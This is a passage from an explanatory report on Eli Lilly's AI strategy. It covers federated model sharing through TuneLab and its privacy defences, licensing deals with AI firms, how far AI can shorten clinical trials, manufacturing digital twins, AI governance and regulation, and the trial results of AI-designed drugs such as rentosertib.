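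Lilly does not seem to have published TuneLab's rule for weighting each company's updates. Schrödinger says that the server aggregates the updates, but not how much each company counts. If Lilly took part with 500,000 molecules and a start-up with 200, proportional averaging would give the start-up about 0.04% of the influence. Equal weights would give it far more, but a few unreliable measurements could then damage the model for everyone. It is also unclear whether Lilly's data are used in every training round or were used only to train the starting model.

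### What the updates can reveal

Keeping data in-house does not keep them entirely secret. Training changes the weights to reduce the model's errors on particular molecules, so a company's update carries traces of those molecules. In a membership inference attack, someone who suspects that a rival is working on a certain compound checks whether the rival's update looks as if the compound was in the training data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that such attacks were more than 90% accurate when the attacker could see a single company's update. More ambitious attacks try to reconstruct the training examples.

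The best-established defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the updates without being able to read any of them. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. With the changes from the example, already multiplied by each company's share of the records, the server would receive:

| Company | Weighted change | Secret numbers | Server receives |
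|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.030 | +4 and +9 | 13.030 |
| B | +0.105 | −4 and +2 | −1.895 |
| C | −0.025 | −9 and −2 | −11.025 |
| Total | +0.110 | 0 | +0.110 |

The server can't interpret the individual numbers, but the secret numbers cancel in the total. The protection is weaker when membership changes. If company C leaves and the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on a certain compound, the others can guess whose compound it was. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups, which is relevant to a platform that grew from about a dozen members to several times that number within its first year.

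Another defence, differential privacy, adds random noise to the updates and gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from them. It also makes the model less accurate, and in the project that Oldenhof and colleagues describe, the loss of accuracy was unacceptable.

Revvity Signals says that members' updates are encrypted on their way to Lilly's outside partner and that the partner returns only finished models. Its claim that this makes it "impossible" for Lilly or anyone else to know about the training data is too strong. Encryption protects an update in transit, but the partner must decrypt it unless the system also uses something like secure aggregation. FLARE offers such tools, though neither Revvity nor Schrödinger says whether TuneLab uses them. A finished model can also leak a little about its training data. The arrangement does keep individual updates away from Lilly, the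 company members have most reason to worry about, so they mainly have to trust the partner and the contract.

TuneLab also reviews summary statistics and the protocols behind each company's data. Schrödinger says this doesn't require access to structures or individual results. Most ADMET tests are standard across the industry, so a solubility protocol reveals little about what a company is trying to cure.

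### What MELLODDY measured

The best public evidence on whether drug companies benefit from training models together comes from MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Its models were simpler than today's, but ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, trained them on about 100 million measurements of some 20 million compounds, plus about 2 billion rougher measurements from screening.

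The companies used different tests and didn't want to disclose which. So they shared the lower part of the model, which learned general features of molecules, and each kept a private upper part that turned those features into predictions for its own tests. They combined their updates at every training step instead of averaging finished copies. Oldenhof and colleagues report that weighting companies by their amount of data worked better than making their contributions more equal.

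All ten companies got slightly better models. The typical shared model closed 4% of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating the strength of an effect. A 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, gives the companies' own classification scores as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. With sharing, a score of 0.70 would rise to about 0.712.

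Two other findings are more encouraging for TuneLab. The range of molecules the models could make confident predictions about grew by about 10%, which should help designers who are exploring unfamiliar chemistry. The gains were also larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body handles a drug, which are the properties ChemLab predicts. Computing was cheap, at about $1.2 million for all ten companies in the final year.

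The benefits were uneven. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies that put in a lot of data "didn't get much out", while those that put in little got more. This is to be expected, since a company with decades of records, such as Lilly in TuneLab's case, has less to learn from others.

Newer projects haven't yet shown how large the gains can be. Five drug companies are testing federated learning on antibodies and similar drugs in a pilot called FAITE, and another group plans to train the public model OpenFold3 on its members' protein structures. Some companies have gone further and shared data directly. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes how the European project eTRANSAFE brought together more than 10,000 drug safety studies. Lilly doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after measurement of TuneLab's models,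 although it has had more than a year of members' data to work with.

### Who gains from sharing

TuneLab looks like a good deal for a small company, which could never afford Lilly's data and may save months by avoiding a single dead end. Daniel Skovronsky, Lilly's chief scientific officer, called it "an equalizer" when it launched, and Lilly expects more than 90% of participants to benefit. The data a company must contribute cost much less than Lilly's. At the $2,000 a molecule estimated above, data on 200 molecules would cost about $400,000, and the company would have done most of that work anyway.

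Lilly's gain is harder to judge. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project". But if 100 members each contributed 200 molecules a year, they would add only 20,000 annually, or 4% of a collection of 500,000. These would be valuable mainly if they differed from what Lilly already has, and some probably do. Circle Pharma, one of the first members, works on macrocycles, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. Macrocycles are ring-shaped molecules, often much larger than those in ordinary pills, so a few hundred measurements of them could improve ChemLab more than thousands of measurements of conventional compounds.

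TuneLab also makes it easy for Lilly to identify companies worth contacting, although Lilly can't see members' molecules through the platform. Lilly interviews applicants and assesses the rigour of their science. More than 600 young companies have introduced themselves this way, and Lilly regularly buys and invests in such firms. TuneLab belongs to Catalyze360, the Lilly division that also offers start-ups venture capital, laboratory space and help with development.

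According to Drug Discovery News, if enough biotech companies adopt TuneLab, its scores could gradually become the usual way to judge an early molecule. Lilly would then quietly influence what the whole industry develops, and small companies would be more closely tied to it. Lilly already decides who may join, which measurements count and which protocols are good enough. Having hundreds of companies rely on the same model is also a scientific risk. If the model wrongly rates a certain kind of molecule as poor, they may all abandon such molecules, and nobody will produce the data that would correct the error.

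Lilly answers that it takes no share of members' drugs and that everyone gets the improved models. This addresses concerns about ownership but only partly addresses those about dependence. A company can leave TuneLab, but it can't easily remove what the model learned from its data, and it loses access to tools it may have built its work around. Most start-ups have more urgent problems, though, and one with 18 months of funding is probably right to accept better predictions now and worry about Lilly's influence later.

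A more basic objection is that existing data, however widely shared, cover only the molecules that companies have chosen to study. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium are leading one such project, Ligand-AI, which measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Public data would help Lilly as much as anyone but would not give it a special position.

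### The deals with AI companies

Lilly had signed about 20 deals to license AI technology by June 2026, according to AI Directory's summary of the Financial Times report. Announcements of such deals usually lead with the largest possible total. The drug company pays part of it upfront and owes the rest, in milestone payments, only if a drug enters trials, wins approval or reaches a certain level of sales. The industry calls this conditional money "biobucks", and most of it is never paid because most drugs fail.

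The largest of the main deals is with Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drug targets and design small molecules. Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront, about 4% of the $2.75 billion maximum. The rights it receives include a possible GLP-1 drug, the same class as Lilly's own obesity treatments.

In April 2026 Lilly signed a deal with Profluent, which designs proteins for editing DNA. *Eli Lilly Inks $2.25B AI Genetics Research Pact With Profluent* (Barbarino, 2026) reports an upfront payment and up to $2.25 billion more in milestones. *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Lilly will have exclusive rights to the resulting medicines. The most recent deal, on 1 December 2026, is with Biolojic Design, an earlier partner that designs antibodies by computer. These antibodies are multispecific, meaning each can bind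 more than one target. *Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact* (Taylor, 2026) puts the conditional payments at more than $1 billion.

| Company | Date | Subject | Upfront | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superluminal Medicines | August 2025 | Drugs for obesity, heart and metabolic disease | Not stated | $1.3 billion in all |
| Insilico Medicine | 2026 | Small molecules, including a possible GLP-1 drug | $115 million | $2.75 billion in all |
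| Profluent | April 2026 | Gene editing | Not stated | $2.25 billion in milestones |
| Absci | June 2026 | Access to an antibody developer | $40 million | Not stated |
| Biolojic Design | December 2026 | Multispecific antibodies | Not stated | More than $1 billion |

The maximum payments total more than $7.3 billion if Absci's $40 million is counted as its whole deal. The published upfront payments total $155 million, about 2% of that. The true share is higher because three upfront amounts are missing, but the headline totals are still a very poor guide to what Lilly has spent. The $115 million upfront payment for Insilico equals less than half a day of Lilly's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

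If Insilico's agreement covered a single drug with the usual one-in-ten chance of approval, and all the conditional money fell due at approval, Lilly could expect to pay $115 million plus a tenth of $2,635 million. That is about $380 million, or roughly 14% of the advertised sum. This is only an illustration, since real milestones come in stages and the deal may produce several drugs or none. Lilly can afford so many of these agreements at once because it owes nothing more for a drug that fails, and the sales of a successful one should easily cover the bill.

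Lilly got something less definite for the $40 million it spent on Absci. Absci designs antibodies with AI, and its injection ABS-201 is meant to treat both pattern baldness and endometriosis. Absci's chief executive, Sean McClain, told Fortune (2026) that the money gives Lilly "tickets to the game", meaning a place close to the work if it turns out well. TuneLab costs Lilly less and lets it follow many more companies' work, though less closely.

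Chai Discovery is a different kind of partner because Lilly wants its software. The two companies first agreed to design biologics together, which are large-molecule drugs such as antibodies. Under a second agreement, from June 2026, selected TuneLab members can try Chai's tools for designing miniproteins, small proteins that bind to a target. Chai says the trial is free, but companies need a licence to develop or test their designs further. Ricks has compared TuneLab to the App Store. The comparison fits this agreement because Lilly provides the customers and an outside developer hopes to sell to them.

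The Chai deal fits Fuchs's rule of buying what speeds up the work and building what sets Lilly apart. Pfizer also has a licence from Chai, so the software can make Lilly faster but can't set it apart from its largest competitors. The Insilico and Profluent deals fit the rule less well, because Lilly is buying exclusive rights, and exclusive rights to a successful drug would set it apart more than any model could. The rule works better for tools than for molecules, which drug companies have always bought from whoever found them first.

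TuneLab is the hardest case for the rule, but the models Lilly shares there predict whether a molecule will dissolve, be broken down by the liver or harm the heart, which nearly every drug company needs to know. They don't predict which targets are worth pursuing or which molecules work best against them, so Lilly can share the models fairly safely as long as it keeps that knowledge to itself.

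## Clinical trials, manufacturing and how much time AI can save

Better models can shorten the search for a drug candidate, but the drug must still go through human trials, and Lilly's two technology leaders seem to disagree about how much faster trials can be. Fuchs told Buntz in January 2026 that nobody can accelerate a trial in cancer or neurology, because biology is the bottleneck. A month later, Rau told Fierce Biotech that he hoped to cut the typical ten years for a new drug to five.

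Rau called the idea of discovering new medicines in three months "particularly damaging and destructive". In MedCity News' *Lilly’s Chief Information & Digital Officer*, he added that even if Lilly did everything perfectly, it couldn't get far below five years because it would still have to wait for medicines to work in the body.

### What five years would require

Suppose that a drug takes four years of discovery and preclinical work, five years of trials and one year of regulatory review.

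| Scenario | Discovery and preclinical | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Discovery takes half as long | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Every stage takes half as long | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Even if discovery were instant, trials and review would still take six years, so Rau's target requires shortening one of them. Faster discovery is realistic. The Decoder's *AI is saving pharma billions in manufacturing and back-office work* reports that Recursion designed an experimental cancer drug in 18 months, which takes the industry about four years on average. If the whole first stage took 18 months, the full process would take seven and a half years.

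Lilly's own average is close to the last six years of the example. In *Innovate*, Eli Lilly says it has cut the time from the first human dose to launch from eleven years to six. It attributes this to making decisions faster and investing "at risk", which means preparing for the next phase before the current one has results. If the drug fails, Lilly loses the money spent preparing. These changes saved as much time as Rau now hopes to save, and Lilly doesn't credit AI with them. They also removed much of the idle time between phases, so AI has less left to remove. The average also depends on the mix of diseases, since an obesity drug can show its effect sooner than one for Alzheimer's.

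Regulators control how long a review takes. The FDA normally aims to decide within about 12 months of an application, or eight for a drug with priority status. Under a voucher scheme that began in 2025, it aims for one or two months. Lilly had one of these vouchers for Foundayo, the obesity pill the FDA approved in April 2026. AI can help a company answer the FDA's questions quickly, but a voucher can save far more time.

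### Enrolment and follow-up

A Lilly executive told Goldman Sachs that the company hadn't really sped up enrolment, and that a one-year diabetes study still took six months to fill. The executive asked why Lilly couldn't fill a tirzepatide trial as fast as Ticketmaster sells out a Taylor Swift concert. Enrolment takes longer partly because participants must meet medical criteria, hear about the risks, give consent and go through screening tests.

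The example below uses the executive's figures for enrolment and follow-up and assumes the rest.

| Part of the trial | What AI could do | Months now | Months if AI halves what it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and preparing hospitals | Predict which ones will find enough patients | 4 | 2 |
| Enrolment | Search health records for eligible patients | 6 | 3 |
| Follow-up of the last patient | Very little | 12 | 12 |
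| Analysis and reports | Find errors in the data and draft documents | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 26 | 19 |

AI would save seven months, or 27%. Cutting five years of trials by the same proportion would leave about 3.7 years. With 18 months of discovery and an eight-month review, the drug would take a little under six years. Rau's five years is possible in theory, but only if nearly everything goes right and the disease doesn't need long follow-up.

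Cancer often does. Many cancer trials end after a set number of deaths instead of on a set date, because survival in two groups can't be compared reliably until enough patients have died. For two groups of equal size, statisticians use this formula:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the existing treatment. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. If the drug cuts the death rate by 30%, HR is 0.7 and the trial needs about 330 deaths.

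Suppose 600 patients join a trial over two years, and half the patients on the existing treatment live for at least two years. The 330th death would come about 45 months after the trial opens, or about 33 months if AI could fill the trial on the first day. Saving a year is worthwhile, but faster enrolment cannot shorten the remaining 33 months.

A company could reach 330 deaths in about 13 months if it enrolled 1,200 patients on the first day. Biology is therefore not an absolute limit, though few cancers have that many suitable patients available at once, and doctors would learn less about the drug's long-term effects. Fuchs's statement is too strong if taken literally, but he probably meant only the follow-up, since he had told Intercontinental Exchange a few months earlier that he wanted to run trials "much faster". The limit is stricter in neurology. Lilly's main trial of its Alzheimer's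 drug Kisunla compared patients after 76 weeks, because the disease progresses slowly and a shorter trial might have missed the benefit.

### Savings in trials so far

Lilly uses algorithms to design trials, choose hospitals and recruit patients, according to IMD, and generative AI to draft documents for regulators. Buntz reported that by June 2026 it was also training its own foundation models on clinical data. Lilly doesn't appear to have published how much any of this shortened a trial. Novo Nordisk, its main competitor in obesity drugs, runs AI agents in live trials to cut weeks or months from development, according to PYMNTS's *Lilly and Novo Show How AI Is Rewiring Big Pharma*, though this is a goal rather than a measured result.

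The available figures on time saved are for paperwork, including patient narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to individual trial participants, usually those who had a serious side effect. According to Emerj figures cited by Larridin, which tracks companies' use of AI, Lilly completed 2,300 narratives with AI and saved 20 to 30 minutes of review on each, or about 770 to 1,150 hours in total. Larridin also lists 10,000 hours saved on medical writing and review, so most of that saving must have come from drafting or from other documents.

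Saving hours of work doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier launch. If 20 reviewers shared the 1,150 hours, each would save about a week and a half, and the trial would end sooner only if the company was waiting for those narratives. The same applies to the 1.4 million hours that Larridin lists for Lilly as a whole. That is about 28 hours for each of its 50,000 employees, or a year's work for nearly 800 people. The saving is useful, but most of it is unrelated to trials.

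### Measuring a drug's effect sooner

Follow-up can get shorter if researchers find a measurement that changes before the patient's health does. Trials of drugs for MASH, a serious form of fatty liver disease, have traditionally required biopsies, in which a doctor takes a piece of the liver with a needle. Many patients refuse them. Lilly collected scans and blood tests alongside biopsies in a Phase 2 trial of tirzepatide. Its newest Phase 3 trials for the disease, registered in September 2025, use only the less invasive tests. This should make enrolment easier, but it shortens follow-up only if the scans also show a benefit earlier.

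AI may find such measurements in data that people can't easily interpret. In October 2026 Lilly licensed a collection of voice recordings for Alzheimer's research, according to EconoTimes' *Eli Lilly Licenses ADDF Speech Dataset for Alzheimer’s Research*. More than 2,000 participants make a recording every three months for three years, and the collection links the recordings to their medical records. A model might detect changes in speech before a memory test shows any decline.

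Regulators would then need evidence that drugs which improve the voice measurement also help patients. Researchers can get that evidence only by following patients until the disease progresses, so the first trials to use a new measurement may take as long as before, and the time savings would come in later trials.

### Inspection and digital twins

According to The Decoder, Rau told The Wall Street Journal that the real benefits of AI had so far come outside drug discovery. His best examples are in manufacturing, where a company repeats the same process millions of times and learns within hours or days whether a change worked.

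Lilly's production lines take 70 or 80 photographs of each auto-injector (the pen-like device that injects a drug such as Zepbound) from all angles within a few hundred milliseconds. In such systems, developers train a neural network on pictures of good and faulty devices. The network then scores how likely each new picture is to show a defect, and the line rejects any device that scores too high.

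Taking many pictures of each device makes the system less likely to miss a crack but more likely to raise a false alarm. If the network wrongly flags one picture in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will reject about 7% of good devices when it checks 75 pictures of each. To keep false rejections below 0.1%, it can wrongly flag only about one picture in 75,000. Rau told MedCity News that AI has "basically eliminated" defects in medicine containers. Eli Lilly's *Supply* (2026) confirms that the system runs across the company's auto-injector lines, but Lilly gives no defect rates from before or after the system was introduced.

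A digital twin is a computer model of a machine, a production line or a whole factory. Engineers build it from sensor readings and knowledge of the process, and check its predictions against real production runs. They can then try thousands of combinations of settings without wasting material. Lilly used a digital twin for a critical step in making tirzepatide. Its engineers had already built and tested what they thought was the best process, but with the twin they found a considerably better one. The Decoder reports that the improvement came from new combinations of pressure and temperature.

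Scot Lindsey, who runs IT for Lilly's manufacturing, described a similar case in Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly taps AI, digital twin technology to boost manufacturing capacity*. Lilly tested the digital twin's predictions in a pilot before using them in production, and the slow step then took far less time. This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone because the improvement occurred in actual production.

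Lilly hasn't said how many extra doses it made. Rau told Forbes that the amount would have been "material in our earnings reports". Tirzepatide brought in $36.5 billion in 2025. If the twin raised sales by 3%, it added about $1.1 billion that year, more than Lilly and Nvidia plan to spend on their joint laboratory over five years.

It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to ending the tirzepatide shortage of 2023 and 2024, because Lilly was also opening new production lines that would have raised output without AI. The company has announced more than $55 billion of investment in manufacturing since 2020.

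McKinsey gives more precise figures for a factory at an unnamed company. Fuchs spoke at the event where the example came up, but the company may not have been Lilly. A digital twin cut the drying time for a drug's active ingredient from 50 hours to 35, and the company could make millions more doses a month. If drying is the slowest step, the factory can process 43% more batches. But if the next-slowest step takes 45 hours, the gain is only 11% until engineers shorten that step too.

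### Robots and forecasting

Lilly has reported less about its plans for robots, which may be less advanced. Fuchs described self-driving forklifts and industrial robots to Buntz. A self-driving forklift uses cameras and laser sensors to locate itself on a map of the warehouse, plan a route and stop for people. Under the January 2026 agreement, NVIDIA wants to help Lilly model entire supply chains and use more robots in production. Neither company has published results from this work. Lilly's AI teams also study readings from its machines, which can reveal a worn part before it breaks.

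Rau reports better results from demand forecasting, where he says AI has outperformed people. A forecasting model learns from past orders and other signals, and estimates both future demand and how wrong that estimate could be. The second number determines how much spare stock a company needs:

spare stock = 2 × weekly forecast error × √(weeks needed to make more)

The factor of 2 covers demand about 98% of the time if errors follow a bell curve. If a forecast is typically wrong by 100,000 pens a week and new pens take nine weeks to make, the company needs 600,000 spare pens (2 × 100,000 × √9). If AI cuts the error to 80,000, the company needs only 480,000 and can send the other 120,000 to patients. Lilly hasn't published its forecast errors, so outsiders can't check how much they improved.

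Better manufacturing mostly helps after approval, by getting a drug to more patients. It can also speed up approval if a trial is waiting for supplies. Lilly is building a plant in Lebanon, Indiana, to make some of its own trial medicines, and expects the first supplies in 2027.

### How Lilly checks its AI projects

By October 2025 Lilly was running more than 1,000 AI projects, according to The Big Unlock's *Thomas Fuchs, Chief AI Officer, Eli Lilly and Company* (2025). The company tracks them in the register Fuchs described and reviews the riskier ones.

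Eli Lilly's *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) requires employees to get approval before they introduce a new AI tool or use an approved one for a new purpose. A team from several departments checks each proposal against Lilly's policies and the law, and may order a risk assessment. Lilly requires bias audits where appropriate, particularly for clinical work and decisions about staff. A model used to recruit trial patients, for example, might keep favouring the kinds of people who joined the past trials it was trained on. Employees must check everything an AI system produces and remain responsible for it. Lilly has an AI certification programme for its technology staff and offers AI courses to all other employees.

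The weak point is the amount of checking people have to do. If AI drafts a document in a minute and a person needs an hour to check it, people will be tempted to skim. That temptation grew in 2026, when Lilly gave employees unlimited use of its in-house language models. Rau is responsible for both the AI procedure and spreading the technology through the company, so independent oversight matters. The board's Audit Committee provides some, but it receives only periodic briefings. Lilly doesn't appear to have published how many projects its reviewers have rejected or stopped.

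### What regulators ask for

Regulators also set their demands according to risk, but they cover fewer uses. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and routine office work such as drafting submissions. Most of Lilly's work on LillyPod is therefore outside the draft's scope, although a molecule designed there must pass the same trials as any other.

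The FDA proposed seven steps for AI within its scope. The company states the question that the model will help answer, defines the model's exact role and rates the risk. It then plans its tests, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The risk rating depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. An AI system that alone decided which trial participants could go home without monitoring would need very strong evidence. A camera that checks auto-injectors would need less evidence if people also tested samples from every batch.

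The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a similar approach in a 2024 paper. For late-stage trials, it wants companies to finalise and document a model before analysing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to make the drug look good. In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten shared principles, including giving each model a clear purpose and monitoring it throughout its use.

European regulators proposed stricter rules for factories in July 2025. Under the draft, a model that makes critical decisions about quality must not learn during use and must always give the same output for the same input. Language models could not make such decisions, though they could help with less important work under a qualified person's supervision. An inspection camera with a fixed network could meet these rules. The AI agents that Lindsey's teams have begun to use in manufacturing could not make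 critical decisions if they run on language models.

Lindsey insists that engineers understand why an AI system recommends a change. This also fits the draft, which calls for companies to record which features of the data led to a decision. The final rules may differ, but the draft's ban on learning during use would keep Lilly from running a factory like its planned laboratories, where the models are retrained on each result. If Lilly retrained an inspection network to recognise a new kind of crack, it would have to test the new version before using it on the production line.

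## Results so far, at Lilly and in trials of AI-designed drugs

Lilly's clearest returns from AI have come from its factories. By early December 2026, it had described one promising drug molecule that AI helped to design. It doesn't appear to have credited Fuchs's programme with any drug now in human trials. Other companies began designing drugs with AI years earlier, so their trials are the best guide to what Lilly can expect.

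### Lilly's own record

The table sorts Lilly's main results by how far outsiders can check them.

| Area | Published measurement | Company statement | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | None known | An AI-proposed fragment improved a molecule, and chemists are reusing it | New drugs in five years instead of ten |
| Software | Model Gateway served 10,000 simultaneous clients without a failure | Scientists can assess billions of molecules on LillyPod | Models that retrain automatically on laboratory results |
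| TuneLab | None known | More than 90% of members should benefit | Models that improve with members' data |
| Laboratories | None known | Lilly has linked models to experiments "at various places in the world" | Agentic laboratories with Nvidia |
| Manufacturing | None known with figures from before and after | A digital twin raised tirzepatide output | More robots and models of whole supply chains |

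The only published measurement is of software capacity, not of how well Lilly's models predict. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI training to drug companies, concluded in *Eli Lilly AI Partnerships* (2026, updated in November) that nobody had published results from Lilly's collaborations with AI companies.

It is too early to expect results from patients. Insilico Medicine, the AI company with which Lilly signed its largest deal of this kind, takes about 30 months from starting a project to the first human test, and considers this fast. At that pace, a project Lilly started when Fuchs arrived in October 2024 would reach its first volunteer in April 2027, and one started on LillyPod in February 2026 would do so in August 2028. If Lilly still has no AI-designed drug in trials at the end of 2028, that will be much stronger evidence against the programme than it is today.

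Lilly could publish other evidence now without revealing a secret molecule. Its scientists could record a model's predictions for 500 new compounds, then make and test all 500 and report how closely the predictions matched the results.

### Innovation Day and today's medicines

Lilly presented its drug pipeline to investors in Boston on 7 December 2026. Its press release for the event, *Lilly to showcase depth and breadth of clinical stage pipeline*, quotes Skovronsky, the chief scientific officer, on a "differentiated research and development engine" but does not mention AI. EconoTimes' *Eli Lilly Broadens Pipeline Beyond Obesity With Up to $30 Billion Buyback* (2026) lists programmes ranging from gene editing to alcohol use disorder and does not mention AI either. Speakers may have discussed AI during the four-hour meeting, but Lilly evidently didn't consider it one of the main points for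 investors. The omission is understandable because the event was about drugs already in trials, and Lilly chose nearly all of those molecules before it had much AI hardware.

Lilly's best-selling medicines also came too early to be evidence for the AI strategy. Mounjaro had been on sale for more than two years when Fuchs started. The Japanese company Chugai discovered the active ingredient of the new obesity pill Foundayo, and Lilly licensed it in 2018. Retatrutide, the likely successor to Zepbound, had completed a Phase 2 trial by 2023. In results Lilly released on the morning of Innovation Day, patients lost an average of 67.9 pounds in 80 weeks on retatrutide, compared with 52.9 pounds on tirzepatide.

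These drugs do show that Lilly is very good at choosing molecules and running trials, which would help any candidate that AI produces. They also set a high standard for Fuchs, whose models have to improve on a research organisation that found these drugs largely without such models.

### Rentosertib

The most advanced drug designed with generative AI is Insilico's rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually stiffens the lungs with scar tissue, has no known cause, and is eventually fatal. Existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

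Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. Its software analysed data from scarred tissue and data on ageing, then ranked possible targets. The top choice was TNIK, an enzyme that helps control several signalling pathways involved in scarring and inflammation. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK well, but the idea of blocking it in fibrosis was new.

A generative model then proposed molecules to fit the enzyme. As *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains, the molecules had to form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid and carry an oily group to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024).

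The first trial in patients, a Phase 2a study, enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned 18 patients to each of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) and 17 to a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and about half the patients also took an approved drug. The main aim was to check safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Insilico's own account, Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, gives these results for the highest dose:

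| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

The difference is about 119 mL, which would be impressive if real, because patients on placebo in earlier trials of lung-fibrosis drugs often lost around 200 mL in a year. But combining the two confidence intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 mL for the difference, so chance could explain it. Insilico also emphasises the best of three doses, and testing three makes it more likely that one will look good by chance.

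In groups this small, one bad measurement can affect the results. One placebo patient's lung capacity changed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An error of that size in one of 17 patients would shift the group's average by 35 mL. Insilico repeated the analysis without this patient and another who had the same problem.

Blood tests provide some independent support. Levels of a protein linked to scar formation fell in all the groups taking rentosertib, and fell most at the highest dose. Patients with larger drops also tended to have better lung function. This suggests that the drug acts on scarring as intended, though the researchers treated the blood tests as exploratory.

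Side effects were about as common on rentosertib as on placebo, and few were serious. Buntz (2025) reported in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that patients who stopped treatment did so mostly because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea. Liver problems could matter more in a longer trial.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity over the year. Insilico previously took nine months to enrol 71 patients at 22 sites. At the same rate per site, it would need about 19 months to enrol 320, so the last patient would finish in early or mid-2029.

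Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, accepts that AI has done little to shorten this part. The company gets to a candidate in 9 to 18 months, he said in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." A good result in 2029 would show that AI can find a working target and a working drug, but one success can't establish whether AI does so more often than people do.

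### Drugs that companies have dropped

Several other AI-designed drugs have failed, for different reasons. Recursion, the company with the robotic laboratory in Salt Lake City, chose its drug REC-994 to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of fragile blood vessels form in the brain. It photographed diseased cells and used AI to look for compounds that made them appear healthy. REC-994 made cells look healthier in a dish, but it showed limited efficacy in patients, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, and Recursion dropped it.

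Exscientia, a British company that Recursion later bought, stopped developing a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type would not work well. If the target was wrong, a better molecule could not have saved the project. Exscientia also designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with the Japanese company Sumitomo. Its development ended after Phase 1 despite a good safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

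Good computer predictions do not guarantee a safe drug. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger, whose design software Lilly has connected to TuneLab, halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that doctors linked to the treatment. The patients were already very ill, and cancer trials carry more risk than most.

### Success rates by phase

Overall success rates matter more than individual cases, which can support either side. In the best-known count, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) studied drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. They found that 75 had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of those were still in trials in 2023, mostly in Phases 1 and 2. The newest count is from the IQVIA Institute, a research group that is part of a large clinical trials company. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares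 small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

| Drugs counted | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Phase 3 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' drugs, 2015 to 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | Not available |
| Small companies using AI, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar companies | Too few to analyse |
| Industry's historical rate | 40–65% | About 40% | About 60% |

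The counts cover different drugs, so the drop from 88% to 75% doesn't mean that AI has got worse. They are also very small. With 21 successes out of 24, the true Phase 1 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%, which is still better than the historical rate. With four out of ten, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 17% to 69%, so AI could have greatly improved the odds in Phase 2 or made them worse.

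The label "AI-discovered" is also loose. As *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains, the 2024 count included old drugs that AI had matched with new diseases, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had suggested. The definition also affects claims about who was first. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in Phase 3 trials in 2025, before rentosertib had entered Phase 3. Chemists designed zasocitinib with the help of Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed.

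### Why passing Phase 1 says little about efficacy

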